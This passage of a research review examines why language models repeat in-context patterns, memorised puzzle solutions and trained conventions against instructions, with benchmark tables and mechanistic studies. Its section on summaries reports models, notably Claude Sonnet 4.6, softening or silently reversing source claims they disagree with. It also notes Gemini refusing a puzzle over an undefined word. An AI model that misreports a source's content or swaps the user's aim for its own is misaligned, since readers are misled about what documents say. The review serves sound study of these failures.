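The two Llama models are the main exception. Llama 3.3 still gave the requested fixed answer 95% of the time after 50 scripted replies. Hermes-4 70B is just as large but scored 2%, so size does not explain the result. Camassa and Shiller suggest that Meta may have put special emphasis on obeying system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. But in this experiment the system prompt only told the model to be a helpful assistant, and the instruction to give the fixed answer came from the user. They also mention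 Llama's conversation format and training data as possible explanations, and leave the question open.

### One word or a full response

Eleven of the 13 models followed instructions more often when they had to write a full response. Only the Llama models did worse. To find the reason, Camassa and Shiller ran two more kinds of test on Gemma-3 27B, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3.

In one test, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while the scripted reply was always "economics". This requires reading the question, but the answer is a single word. Gemma followed the instruction in 20% of trials and GPT-5.2 in 17%, a little above their scores of 8% and 10% with "USA". In the other test, the model had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal, while the scripted replies were about geography. A second version swapped the two topics. GPT-5.2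 succeeded in 94% and 79% of trials in the two versions, and Gemma in 40% and 42%. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output helps models follow the instruction, but engaging with the question does not.

The data support this for Gemma and GPT-5.2, although the varied answers were also longer, which may be part of the reason. Llama showed the opposite pattern, scoring 99% on "USA" but only 73% and 51% on the random facts. Camassa and Shiller describe Llama as near the ceiling on both new tests, but this is true only of the classification test.

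They attribute the gap to two mechanisms. When every scripted reply is "EU", an induction head has an exact match to copy. When the replies differ, the model has no single word to copy and relies more on function vectors, which are compact internal representations of a task that certain attention heads build from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) provide the background in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* In 12 models, they disabled the heads behind one mechanism while sparing the main heads behind the other. Without the function-vector heads, the models became much worse at learning tasks from ten examples. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling the induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads.

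This result could equally count against the explanation. Fifty French translations are examples of a task, and function-vector heads should pick up "translate into French" from them. If those heads matter most for learning from examples, they might have made the pattern stronger in the full responses. Camassa and Shiller did not examine their models' internals, so the evidence for the behavioural difference is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

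### When the instruction agrees with training

Some of the fixed answers matched what the models had learned to value or believe, and others contradicted it. On average across all models, they followed the instruction to answer "I love being helpful" in 32% of trials when the scripted answer was "I hate being helpful", and in 18% when the two sentences were swapped. They followed the instruction to answer "The earth is round" in 33% of trials and "The earth is flat" in 23%.

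In these tests a learned prior and an in-context pattern act on the same choice. The margin from the previous section gains a third part:

margin after N scripted replies = margin without instruction or pattern + shift from the instruction − shift from the N replies

When the instruction asks for "I hate being helpful", training a model to be helpful probably makes it much less likely to write that sentence, and the scripted replies push the same way. If the instructed and scripted sentences are swapped, training works against the pattern. Camassa and Shiller recorded only the answers, so the size of each influence is unknown.

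Most of the average difference comes from a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the fixed-answer instructions that agreed with its training and 6% of those that did not. For five of the 13 models, the difference was at most one percentage point or slightly reversed. Results were less consistent for full responses. When models had to express a liking or dislike of being helpful in their answers, GPT-5.2 did 48 points better with the instruction to like it, Kimi K2 did 51 points worse, and Opus hardly differed.

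### Repeating a button that pays badly

Unlike these scripted replies, the actions in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) earn rewards. The researchers told the model that it was in a room with ten buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average, and that it should collect as much as possible. They then showed it a list of earlier presses and rewards. To make the list, they generated between two and ten random presses and repeated the last one up to 100 times. They measured the probability that the model assigned to each button.

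Gemma2 2B picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, and the 27B version did so 14% of the time. These figures exclude presses where the most frequent button was also the best so far, which were counted separately. The smaller model was therefore copying a bad choice even though the prompt showed a better one, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. The larger model had a different fault, keeping to the best button it had seen and tending to leave others untried.

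The researchers suspect that the bias comes from pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting that a text will continue as before. Further training with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the buttons, cut the small model's choices of the frequent button from 70% to 35% when the list contained at most ten repetitions, but the bias remained strong after many repetitions.

The larger Gemma model did better here. With scripted replies, however, Gemma-3 27B gave the requested fixed answer less often than Gemma-3 12B, and Qwen3 235B gave it less often than Qwen3 30B.

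Repeating an action that earns little reward resembles a habit more than "fonder" does. But it is not a case of outcome devaluation. The model never used the random presses to earn a reward, and the reward from the repeated button was poor from the start rather than losing its value after the model had learned to press it.

### Patterns that end with the conversation

A rat's habit lasts overnight, but an in-context pattern leaves no trace in a model's weights, so the model is no more inclined to write "EU" in the next conversation. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reports a direct comparison. After a conversation that had argued against rehiring someone called Alex, a user asked for an email bringing Alex back, and Claude wrote it in 2 of 15 runs. When the same request opened a new conversation, the five models tested, including Claude, wrote the email in all 55 runs. A second request,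 in the opposite direction, succeeded in all 75 runs.

Deleting only part of a history helps too. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao et al., 2026) studied agents, models that act step by step, in simulated settings such as games and online shops. The agents tended to imitate their own earlier responses. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points over eight tasks when the software kept the whole history, 68.9 when it periodically deleted everything except the latest round, and 64.9 when it kept only the last six rounds. Shorter prompts may help for other reasons as well, but the tokens of a new response attended strongly to tokens at the same position in earlier responses, as one would expect if the agents were copying.

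A pattern that disappears in a new conversation can still be a habit under the definition, which requires a cue and an action that persists when its outcome is unwanted, but sets no minimum lifetime. Habits in animals also depend on their surroundings. A change of surroundings can restore goal-directed control in Bouton's rats, and nobody concludes that they never had a habit. But a new conversation removes more than a change of surroundings does. A rat that leaves the box loses the cue but keeps the effect of its practice. For a model, the transcript is both the cue and the whole record of practice, so deleting it removes both.

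The tendency to continue repetitions of any kind does last, because training stored it in the weights, and repeated text triggers it in every new conversation. If anything here is a habit, this general tendency is a better candidate than the answer "EU".

Repetition also seems to work differently in models than in people, whose habits usually strengthen over many repetitions. *AMEL* (2026) tested how a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers shifts a model's next verdict, and found the same shift after five turns as after fifty. However, several of the models Camassa and Shiller tested did comply less after more scripted replies.

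*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses "habit" to mean behaviour that carries over from one turn to the next. For a behaviour such as refusing to answer, the paper adds the probability that a model refuses again after refusing to the probability that it answers again after answering. The sum would be 1 if the previous turn made no difference. In three open models, it averaged about 1.6 for refusals and 1.1 for factual errors. The influence of earlier turns may explain this, but so may the order of the questions. The researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one dangerous request would probably refuse a similar one anyway. The carryover weakened when they shuffled the questions, which fits either explanation. They did not test devaluation.

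### A reasonable reading of the transcript

Another possible explanation for these failures is that the model infers what the user wants from the transcript. A user who asks for "USA", gets "EU" fifty times and carries on without complaint may be content with "EU". Answering "EU" again would then be goal-directed, even though it breaks the instruction.

Hermes-4 was instructed to translate questions into Russian after 43 scripted replies in French. In its written reasoning, it noted the contradiction and wrote that the user had perhaps intended French and made a mistake in the instruction. It then answered in French.

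Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) give a more systematic example in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to read one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and gray. Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%. Inserting the sentence "The mouse eats crumbs" between the instruction and the completion made the model prefer "mouse" again, while inserting "The letter eats crumbs", which fits the new meaning, changed almost nothing. Without the redefinition, neither kind of sentence had much effect. If the model were merely copying a recent word, the effect should not depend so much on how the inserted sentence relates to the instruction. However, the study tested only one model, and it used a single inserted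 sentence instead of a long repetition.

If models are drawing conclusions about the user, they should stop following the pattern once they learn that it means nothing. Camassa and Shiller tested this with six models. They added to the "USA" instruction that the earlier replies were scripted, that the scripting would end at some point, and that the model should then take care to answer "USA".

| Model | Followed, without the explanation | Followed, with it |
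|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

Five of the six models improved, as the charitable account predicts. GPT-5.2 started far above the 10% it scored in the main experiment, probably because this comparison used the version with reasoning. Llama's perfect score halved, which could hardly happen by chance with 15 trials at each of many lengths, though Camassa and Shiller attribute the fall to noise in a small sample. The explanation also mentions "EU", which may have made that answer more likely.

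The scores are harder to explain as sensible inference when the user has said that the replies were scripted. That leaves the model nothing to infer, yet Gemini still followed the instruction only 11% of the time and Sonnet less than half the time.

The gap between short and full answers supports the same conclusion. Fifty replies in French are as good a clue to what the user wants as fifty replies of "EU", but most models followed the instruction far more often when the earlier replies were in French. GPT-5.2 also followed the instruction 94% of the time in the test with sentences about a random animal, which are as pointless as answering a factual question with "USA". Doubt that the user really wants a pointless answer therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap. In *AMEL*, previous answers shifted the model's next verdict even though they concerned other questions and the user had expressed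 no opinion, so they were no guide to that verdict. The shift was about twice as large on questions where the model had already been uncertain.

Camassa and Shiller also asked models, just before the last question, to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but did so 93% of the time, so expecting the pattern to continue is not enough to make a model continue it. Asking for a prediction also changed how some models behaved. GPT-5.2's rate of following the instruction rose from 10% to 33%, as if the question had served as a reminder, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41% to 14%.

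Another of Hermes-4's chains of reasoning is the clearest evidence against the charitable account, though it is a single example. After eight scripted replies of "EU", the model wrote that these had been mistakes, that the user wanted "USA" and that it should answer "USA" from then on, but it then answered "EU" again.

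## Changed puzzles and trained answering conventions

In the contest tasks, the familiar answer was usually a single word, digit or spelling. A model may have learned the whole solution to a famous puzzle and may reproduce it after someone has changed the puzzle. Post-training can also teach a model to answer in certain ways, such as with bullet points, that it keeps using when a user forbids them. Both failures occur in models from 2025 and 2026.

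### A boat that drifts

In a common type of school problem, a boat travels at 15 km/h in still water and takes 8 hours to sail downstream from A to B on a current of 3 km/h. The student has to work out how long the return trip takes.

1. Downstream, the current adds to the boat's speed, which makes 15 + 3 = 18 km/h.
2. In 8 hours the boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km.
3. On the way back, the current slows the boat to 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, so the return takes 144 / 12 = 12 hours.

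*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed one word, so that the boat spends the 8 hours drifting. A drifting boat moves only as fast as the current, so A and B are 3 × 8 = 24 km apart, and the return takes 24 / 12 = 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 still added 15 and 3, and answered 12 hours. It made the same mistake with "floating" in place of "drifting", but accounted for the change when the problem used both words together. One word may have been too weak a cue, or o1 may have treated "drifting" as a loose way of saying "going downstream".

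The paper introduces RoR-Bench, a Chinese test set of 158 text problems and 57 image problems, each paired with a changed version. Seventeen annotators collected simple puzzles from the internet, mostly brain teasers and reasoning problems for children. They changed each puzzle so that it needed a different method, had only one reasonable answer and kept as much of the original wording as possible. Each model tried every problem five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The table gives scores on the text problems.

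| Model | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% |
| o1 | 86% | 30% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 82% | 21% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 13% |

None of the 23 models scored above 30% on the changed problems, and the average drop was 52 points. Thirty-two of the changed problems, such as finding an odd ball with an inaccurate balance, have no solution. Models did especially badly on these, with o1 scoring 14% and DeepSeek-R1 scoring 3%. But the unsolvable problems do not account for the low overall scores, because o1's score on the other changed problems works out to only about 34%.

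A model may score low on a changed puzzle because the original interferes or because it cannot solve the new one in any form. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, ran a control to separate these explanations. They made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small edits, then rewrote 64 of the trivial versions in new words with the same logic. One original has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The rewritten version replaces the chameleons with fans of three football clubs.

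Every model did better on the rewritten puzzles than on the equally easy ones that resembled the originals. So the models could handle some of the logic they had got wrong, and the familiar wording was at least partly responsible for their errors. This result answers the first question about habits, whether a familiar cue triggers the response, in the same way as Wang's replacement of "doctor" with "class".

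Recognizing a puzzle helps a model if the memorized solution applies, but can mislead it otherwise. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that accuracy on classic probability puzzles fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the puzzles without changing their structure. The researchers also tested a reversed version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant has picked one of three doors and may switch after the host opens another. Several models still recommended switching, which is right in the classic problem but wrong in this version.

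### Later models and a human comparison

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) introduced 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles and tested eleven models on them. o3 scored 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-4o 30%. Five smaller open models scored between 22% and 50%. The paper says that models were near-perfect on the original puzzles and that people did better than models on the variants, but it gives no figures for either. The size of the drop from originals to variants is therefore less certain than in RoR-Bench.

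Some of the paper's answers are also debatable. In one old puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that have not eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they must be dead. The variant changes three years to three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude all still gave the lions as the answer, and their explanations were that after three days without food the animals would be dead or too weak to attack. The human answer in the paper is the room of fires, because the puzzle mentions a fireplace, but that reasoning is not much more convincing. Still, the models' explanations repeat the new number correctly while keeping the old conclusion.

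*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) used a clearer version of this puzzle, in which one of the rooms is empty. Its test consists of 30 riddles from the internet, each paired with a version that has no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is named Sunday. In the changed version, he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle to solve.

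Nine models answered each item ten times, without extended reasoning, and one hundred people answered six items each. The graders accepted alternative answers that worked logically, including some ingenious ones to the changed riddles. To measure memorization, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The last column shows how many riddles each model reproduced almost exactly.

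| | Original | Changed | Originals recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
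| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

In 91% of their errors on the changed riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none. Memory of the original seems to be part of the cause, because the more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the changed version. But memory alone does not determine whether a model solves a changed riddle. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the changed ones right.

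Unlike the models, people did better on the changed riddles than on the originals. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people choose their way of reasoning more flexibly. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, while the models evidently knew many of the riddles. People who know the original riddle about a horse called Sunday might also get the Monday version wrong.

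These nine models include the newest tested in any of the puzzle studies described here. A limited search of research papers found no results on these tests for models released in autumn 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score suggests that such models could do much better than the average.

### The Einstellung effect

People sometimes miss a simple solution because a practised one comes to mind, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, or mental set. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the water-jug experiments of Abraham and Edith Luchins, in which participants kept using a complicated method when an easier one would have worked.

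Suppose the jugs hold 23, 49 and 3 litres, and the task is to measure out 20. Someone who has just solved several problems by filling the largest jug and pouring off water into the other two can use the same method again, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20. Filling the 23-litre jug and pouring off 3 is quicker, but people who have practised the longer method tend to overlook this.

In the changed puzzles, unlike in this example, the practised solution is wrong rather than just slow. The practice also happened during training rather than a few minutes earlier, although Camassa and Shiller's scripted replies did build up a pattern within a single session.

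The Einstellung effect is not a habit in the strict sense either. The person solving the water-jug problem wants 20 litres and gets them. Even when a practised method gives a wrong answer, the person may not realise it is wrong, so using the method is not like working for a devalued outcome. A model that has not detected the change in a puzzle is in the same position.

Haq and colleagues tried to induce a mental set in three models with sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where a solver can ignore the 7 on both sides. In some runs, the models first saw sums without this shortcut. The order made no difference to the number of steps in correct solutions, where a mental set should have appeared. But with only six problems of each kind, the test could easily have missed an effect.

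*MedEinst* (2026) tests for the effect in medical diagnosis, using cases that suggest a familiar illness but contain subtle evidence for a different one. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly chose the familiar illness 61% of the time, more often than some models that were worse at ordinary diagnosis. The problem therefore extends beyond brain teasers to a setting where a wrong answer could harm patients.

### Conventions that a user forbids

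Assistants also have usual ways of answering, such as organising advice in bullet points, adding comments to code and giving correct answers. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can depart from such conventions. It reverses the standards that people follow when they write example answers for post-training, which produces eight types of instruction. Four of these ask for code without comments, text with deliberate flaws, wrong answers, and answers without normal formatting, such as advice on several points with no bullets, lists or paragraph breaks. The other four are question correction, instructional induction, changes of instruction partway through a prompt, and counterfactual answering.

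The test has 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. The table gives English scores for eight of the models, overall and for three of the types.

| Model | Overall | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 76% | 83% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 74% | 84% | 73% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 76% | 57% | 86% |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67% | 80% | 47% | 90% |
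| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 83% | 45% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 69% | 29% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34% | 72% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 30% | 76% | 16% | 14% |

How reliably a model breaks a convention when instructed seems to depend on the convention, so the results do not suggest a general inability to do so. Every model left out the comments most of the time, but formatting was much harder for most of them. Claude 4 Opus gave wrong answers on request in 90% of cases but followed the formatting instructions in fewer than half. Similarly, PaLM copied misspellings far more reliably than it altered proverbs.

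A low score can have causes other than habit. A model that refuses to give a wrong answer may be following its training to be truthful, which conflicts with the instruction. The evidence that the conventions come from post-training is indirect. The benchmark's developers point out that Qwen's instruction-tuned models did badly, but its reasoning models scored higher and were post-trained too. Comparing the same model before and after a stage of training would be a stronger test. The developers also concede that some of the requests may have no practical use and compare them to IQ test questions.

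Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* by leaving out the reminder. In some of their 300 items, a conversation sets a rule that goes against a model's usual behaviour, such as putting a file's destination before its source in a command or never writing in the first person. After 10 to 15 distracting turns, the model has to apply the rule at the first attempt. Other items never state a rule. In one kind, the model should learn from earlier exchanges to use less jargon when a user seems confused. After two unrelated turns, the user shows signs of confusion again, and the model should simplify its language without being told to.

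The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65% overall. Models averaged 17.6% on items that required inhibiting a response and 75.0% on items that required learning a preference. This fits the idea that giving up a default is harder than acquiring a new one. But the inhibition score doesn't measure only trained conventions, since the benchmark also covers things like avoiding a tool that has just failed. A model might also fail because it lost track of the rule during the distraction, although the conversations are only about 500 tokens long. Forgetting is a less likely explanation in *Inverse IFEval*, where many of the prompts state the unusual request outright.

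### Summaries that correct their source

A summary should report what a document claims, whether or not the claim is true. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models do this when they disagree with the document. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were the same except that one made a claim the model accepts and the other made the opposite claim. The measure is a difference between two rates:

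faithfulness gap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees − share when it disagrees

A faithful summary could include a disclaimer if it was clearly separate. A summary counted as unfaithful if it softened the claim, reversed it or labelled it false within the summary itself.

All 22 model versions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest and faithfully summarized only two thirds of the documents it disagreed with. On political, moral and other subjects where the models had no firm belief, their summaries were almost always faithful. This control shows that the models could do the task and that the effect depends on the content of the claim.

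The study also compares training stages, which *Inverse IFEval* does not. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, had a gap of 4.2 points after fine-tuning on example answers. The gap was 31.2 points after direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that silently stated the opposite of the source rose from 6% to 47%. The model presumably already knew the relevant facts before DPO, so DPO explains the increase better than pretraining does.

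Zahraei and colleagues therefore show a trained default overriding the task, but this need not be a habit. A model that softens a dangerous health claim may be trying to protect the reader, which would make the change goal-directed even if the user didn't ask for it. That defence is weaker when the summary reverses the claim without warning, because the reader then believes the source supports a claim that it contradicts.

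### Did the model notice?

A model that answers "12 hours" to the drifting-boat problem may have missed the word "drifting", treated it as the user's mistake, or interpreted it as intended and still given the familiar solution. The third case is closest to a habit, because the model gives the old response even though it registered the change.

The main results of RoR-Bench, *PHANTOM RECALL* and *The Riddle Riddle* are compatible with all three explanations, because scores for right and wrong answers cannot distinguish between them. The second explanation is less plausible for much of *Inverse IFEval*, since an instruction such as "no bullet points" is unlikely to look like a typing error. But an answer in the wrong format does not show whether the model overlooked the instruction or failed to act on it.

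Yan and colleagues tested the second explanation by adding a sentence that guaranteed the problems were correct and told the model to follow their literal meaning. If models had been repairing supposed typing errors, this should have stopped them. On the changed problems, o1 improved from 30% to 41%, GPT-4.5 from 27% to 37% and DeepSeek-R1 from 23% to 26%. The average drop between original and changed problems shrank only from 52 to 47 points. Some of this small gain may have come from closer reading, since the added sentence also directs attention to the wording.

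The assurance also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%, partly because the model became too literal. When asked whether a coin game was fair, it declined to answer because the puzzle had not defined "fair".

Still, some models do correct the user's wording. In one puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed it so that the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and can never collide head-on. Three models gave the original answer, a 3/4 chance of a collision, and one explained that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That is a sensible guess, because the changed phrase looks like a mistake.

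Some of the corrections that Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* are harder to defend. One puzzle explicitly states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a classic exercise in moving discs between pegs. A model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Another puzzle specified that a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile. The model interpreted this as temporarily infertile, which turned the puzzle back into the famous problem about a growing rabbit population.

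Jang and colleagues also measured how often models notice a change. They altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzle questions, then had a second language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each piece of reasoning and judge whether it took account of the changed conditions. This gives a score for the runs that did:

accuracy after noticing = correct runs that registered the change / all runs that registered the change

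On 34 problems adapted from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B registered the change in 82% of runs but answered correctly in only 49% of those. In about 42% of all runs, it registered the change and gave a wrong answer, while in about 16% it gave a wrong answer without registering the change. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not produce long reasoning, these shares were about 31% and 23%. Failure to register the change therefore explains only a minority of the errors in both models.

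Some of the other errors were ordinary mistakes rather than returns to the old solution, since competition problems are difficult even for a model that understands the condition. Jang and colleagues therefore also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and changed problems. In runs with wrong answers, the reasoning grew more similar to the original solution as it went on, which suggests that the old method caused at least some of the errors.

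Their accuracy score separates overlooking a change from the other two explanations, but not those two from each other, because a model that notices a condition and then dismisses it as a typo has still registered it. Only the content of the reasoning can show which of the two applies. Zahraei and colleagues sorted the reasoning behind the summaries with a similar question in mind. When GPT-4o misreported a source, its reasoning typically never mentioned whether the claim was true, so it is unclear whether it had registered a conflict. In 65% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it as written. In those cases, it had clearly noticed the claim and replaced the aim it was given with a different one.

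Another of their categories covers cases where the reasoning commits to a faithful summary but the summary is unfaithful. Similarly, Hermes-4's reasoning settled on "USA", but its answer was "EU". Such cases are the best behavioural evidence for the third explanation, but written reasoning is also part of a model's output and may leave out what produced the answer.

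## How memory and prompt compete inside the network

The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can show whether a familiar response was competing with the one it gave, even if its written reasoning does not mention the familiar response. In open models, researchers can also change parts of the network and see whether the answer changes.

### Interference behind a correct answer

In Wang's experiment, which redefines "doctor" as "forest", interference is the amount by which the familiar word lowers the margin between "forest" and "hospital":

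interference = average margin with neutral words − margin with the familiar word

For "doctor" in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, this gives 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61. "Forest" went from about 17 million times as likely as "hospital" to about 3,000 times as likely, so the model would still pick the correct word almost every time.

"Doctor" is an extreme example. Across all 176 words, each tested in four prompt formats, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest average interference, 2.71. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had the lowest, 1.31, and in that model the familiar word lowered the margin in only 61% of the prompts.

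Interference also varied with the kind of redefinition. The last column of the table shows how much interference grew with the strength of the prior, which is how strongly a model prefers the familiar answer when the prompt contains no new definition. Interference and prior strength are both differences of log probabilities.

| Redefinition | Example | Average interference | Added interference per unit of prior strength |
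|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "apple" means "river" | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Another sense or a name | "jaguar" means "car" | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | 2.54 | 0.185 |
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | 1.16 | 0.026 (not reliably above zero) |

Each extra unit of prior strength adds much less than one unit of interference, whereas it would add roughly one if a definition added the same amount to every margin. The definition therefore seems to offset most of a stronger prior. Opposites may be an exception because their prompts asked for "a synonym of" the redefined word, while the others asked for "a word related to" it.

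After adjusting for prior strength and several other factors, Wang found that interference fell by 0.32 for each unit of log model size and was 0.74 lower in instruction-tuned models. Without these adjustments, tuned models averaged less interference than their base models in the three pairs with 7 to 9 billion weights, but more in the two pairs of smaller models.

### Restoring the new meaning

To find where the lost margin could be recovered, Wang used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. The experiment covered five models with 1 to 2 billion weights and used only the prompts that redefined a word as its opposite. Wang copied values from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one at three places: the word being defined, the new meaning given in the definition, and the word in the final question.

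recovery = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole margin. Patching all three places gave a recovery between 0.92 and 1.06. This is partly to be expected, because the two prompts contain different words at two of those places, and copying values there early in the network comes close to replacing the familiar word with the neutral one. Patching only those two places, at the same layer, gave a recovery between 0.59 and 0.89.

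The word that states the new meaning is more informative because it is the same in both prompts. Wang took the values for this word from a different item and left the other two patches unchanged. Recovery then fell in all 142 cases, and average recovery was below zero in every model.

A model gives each token a raw score, or logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log probabilities. With the mismatched values, the logit of the familiar answer still dropped by 5.3 to 13.7, depending on the model, but the logit of the instructed answer dropped further, by 7.7 to 16.9. Weakening the familiar answer is therefore not enough if the new meaning is also lost.

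The mismatched values usually came from a definition with a different new meaning, so they may have made the instructed answer less likely just by favoring another word. The experiment also cannot explain why stronger priors cause more interference, because it used the one kind of redefinition where stronger priors did not increase interference.

### Memory heads and in-context heads

Most work on individual attention heads has tested models with false factual statements rather than instructions. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" is the memorized answer and "London" is the answer from the prompt. The prompt contains no instruction about which to give, so neither is an instructed answer in the sense used in earlier sections.

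The researchers combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time, the memorized capital 43% of the time, and neither in the remaining cases.

Attention heads share the work with feed-forward layers, which process the information at each position separately and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. Every head and feed-forward layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes the final logits. Researchers can therefore estimate what each one contributes to the margin between two answers:

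margin between two answers ≈ sum of the contributions of all heads and feed-forward layers

Yu and colleagues used this method to identify memory heads, which favour the memorized answer, and in-context heads, which favour the answer in the prompt. They then multiplied the output of one memory head by various factors. With the best factor, −0.7, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share of memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%.

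A negative factor reverses the head's contribution rather than just weakening it, so the head counteracts the memorized answer. The result shows that a single head can control most of these answers, but not that this head was responsible for all the memorized answers in the unmodified model.

Making the model rely on memory was harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of memorized answers to only about 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) also reports that it is easier to induce copying from the prompt than recall from memory.

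The memory head turned out to be specialised. The tokens it promotes most strongly are largely geographical, and when Yu and colleagues tested the same change on a broader set of facts, the model gave fewer memorized answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more invalid ones. If the head promoted memorized answers in general, the change should have worked there too.

This study also tests the effect of repetition more directly than the experiments with swapped names in Python, because the researchers could search Pythia's pretraining text. The more often a country appeared in that text, the more often the model gave the memorized capital. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the test on 31 models, using general word frequencies instead of counts from the training text. They found a clear relation in 17 of the models but none in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Models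 trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly enough that frequency stops mattering, or general word frequencies may not match the frequencies in those models' training text.

Fouilhé and colleagues also found that the wording of the question could change how often a model gave the memorized answer by 80 percentage points or more. When they placed 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of answers Pythia-2.8B took from the prompt rose from 29% to 93%. The same kind of text often had the opposite effect in Qwen3 and Ministral models. Testing a single prompt format is therefore a poor way to measure how strongly a model relies on memory.

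### Recalling a fact or suppressing a copy

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that attention heads help the memorized answer win mainly by holding back the alternative rather than by promoting the memorized answer. Each prompt begins with "Redefine:", makes a false statement, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then repeats the sentence up to the false answer. The study used 10,000 prompts for each model, all based on facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement.

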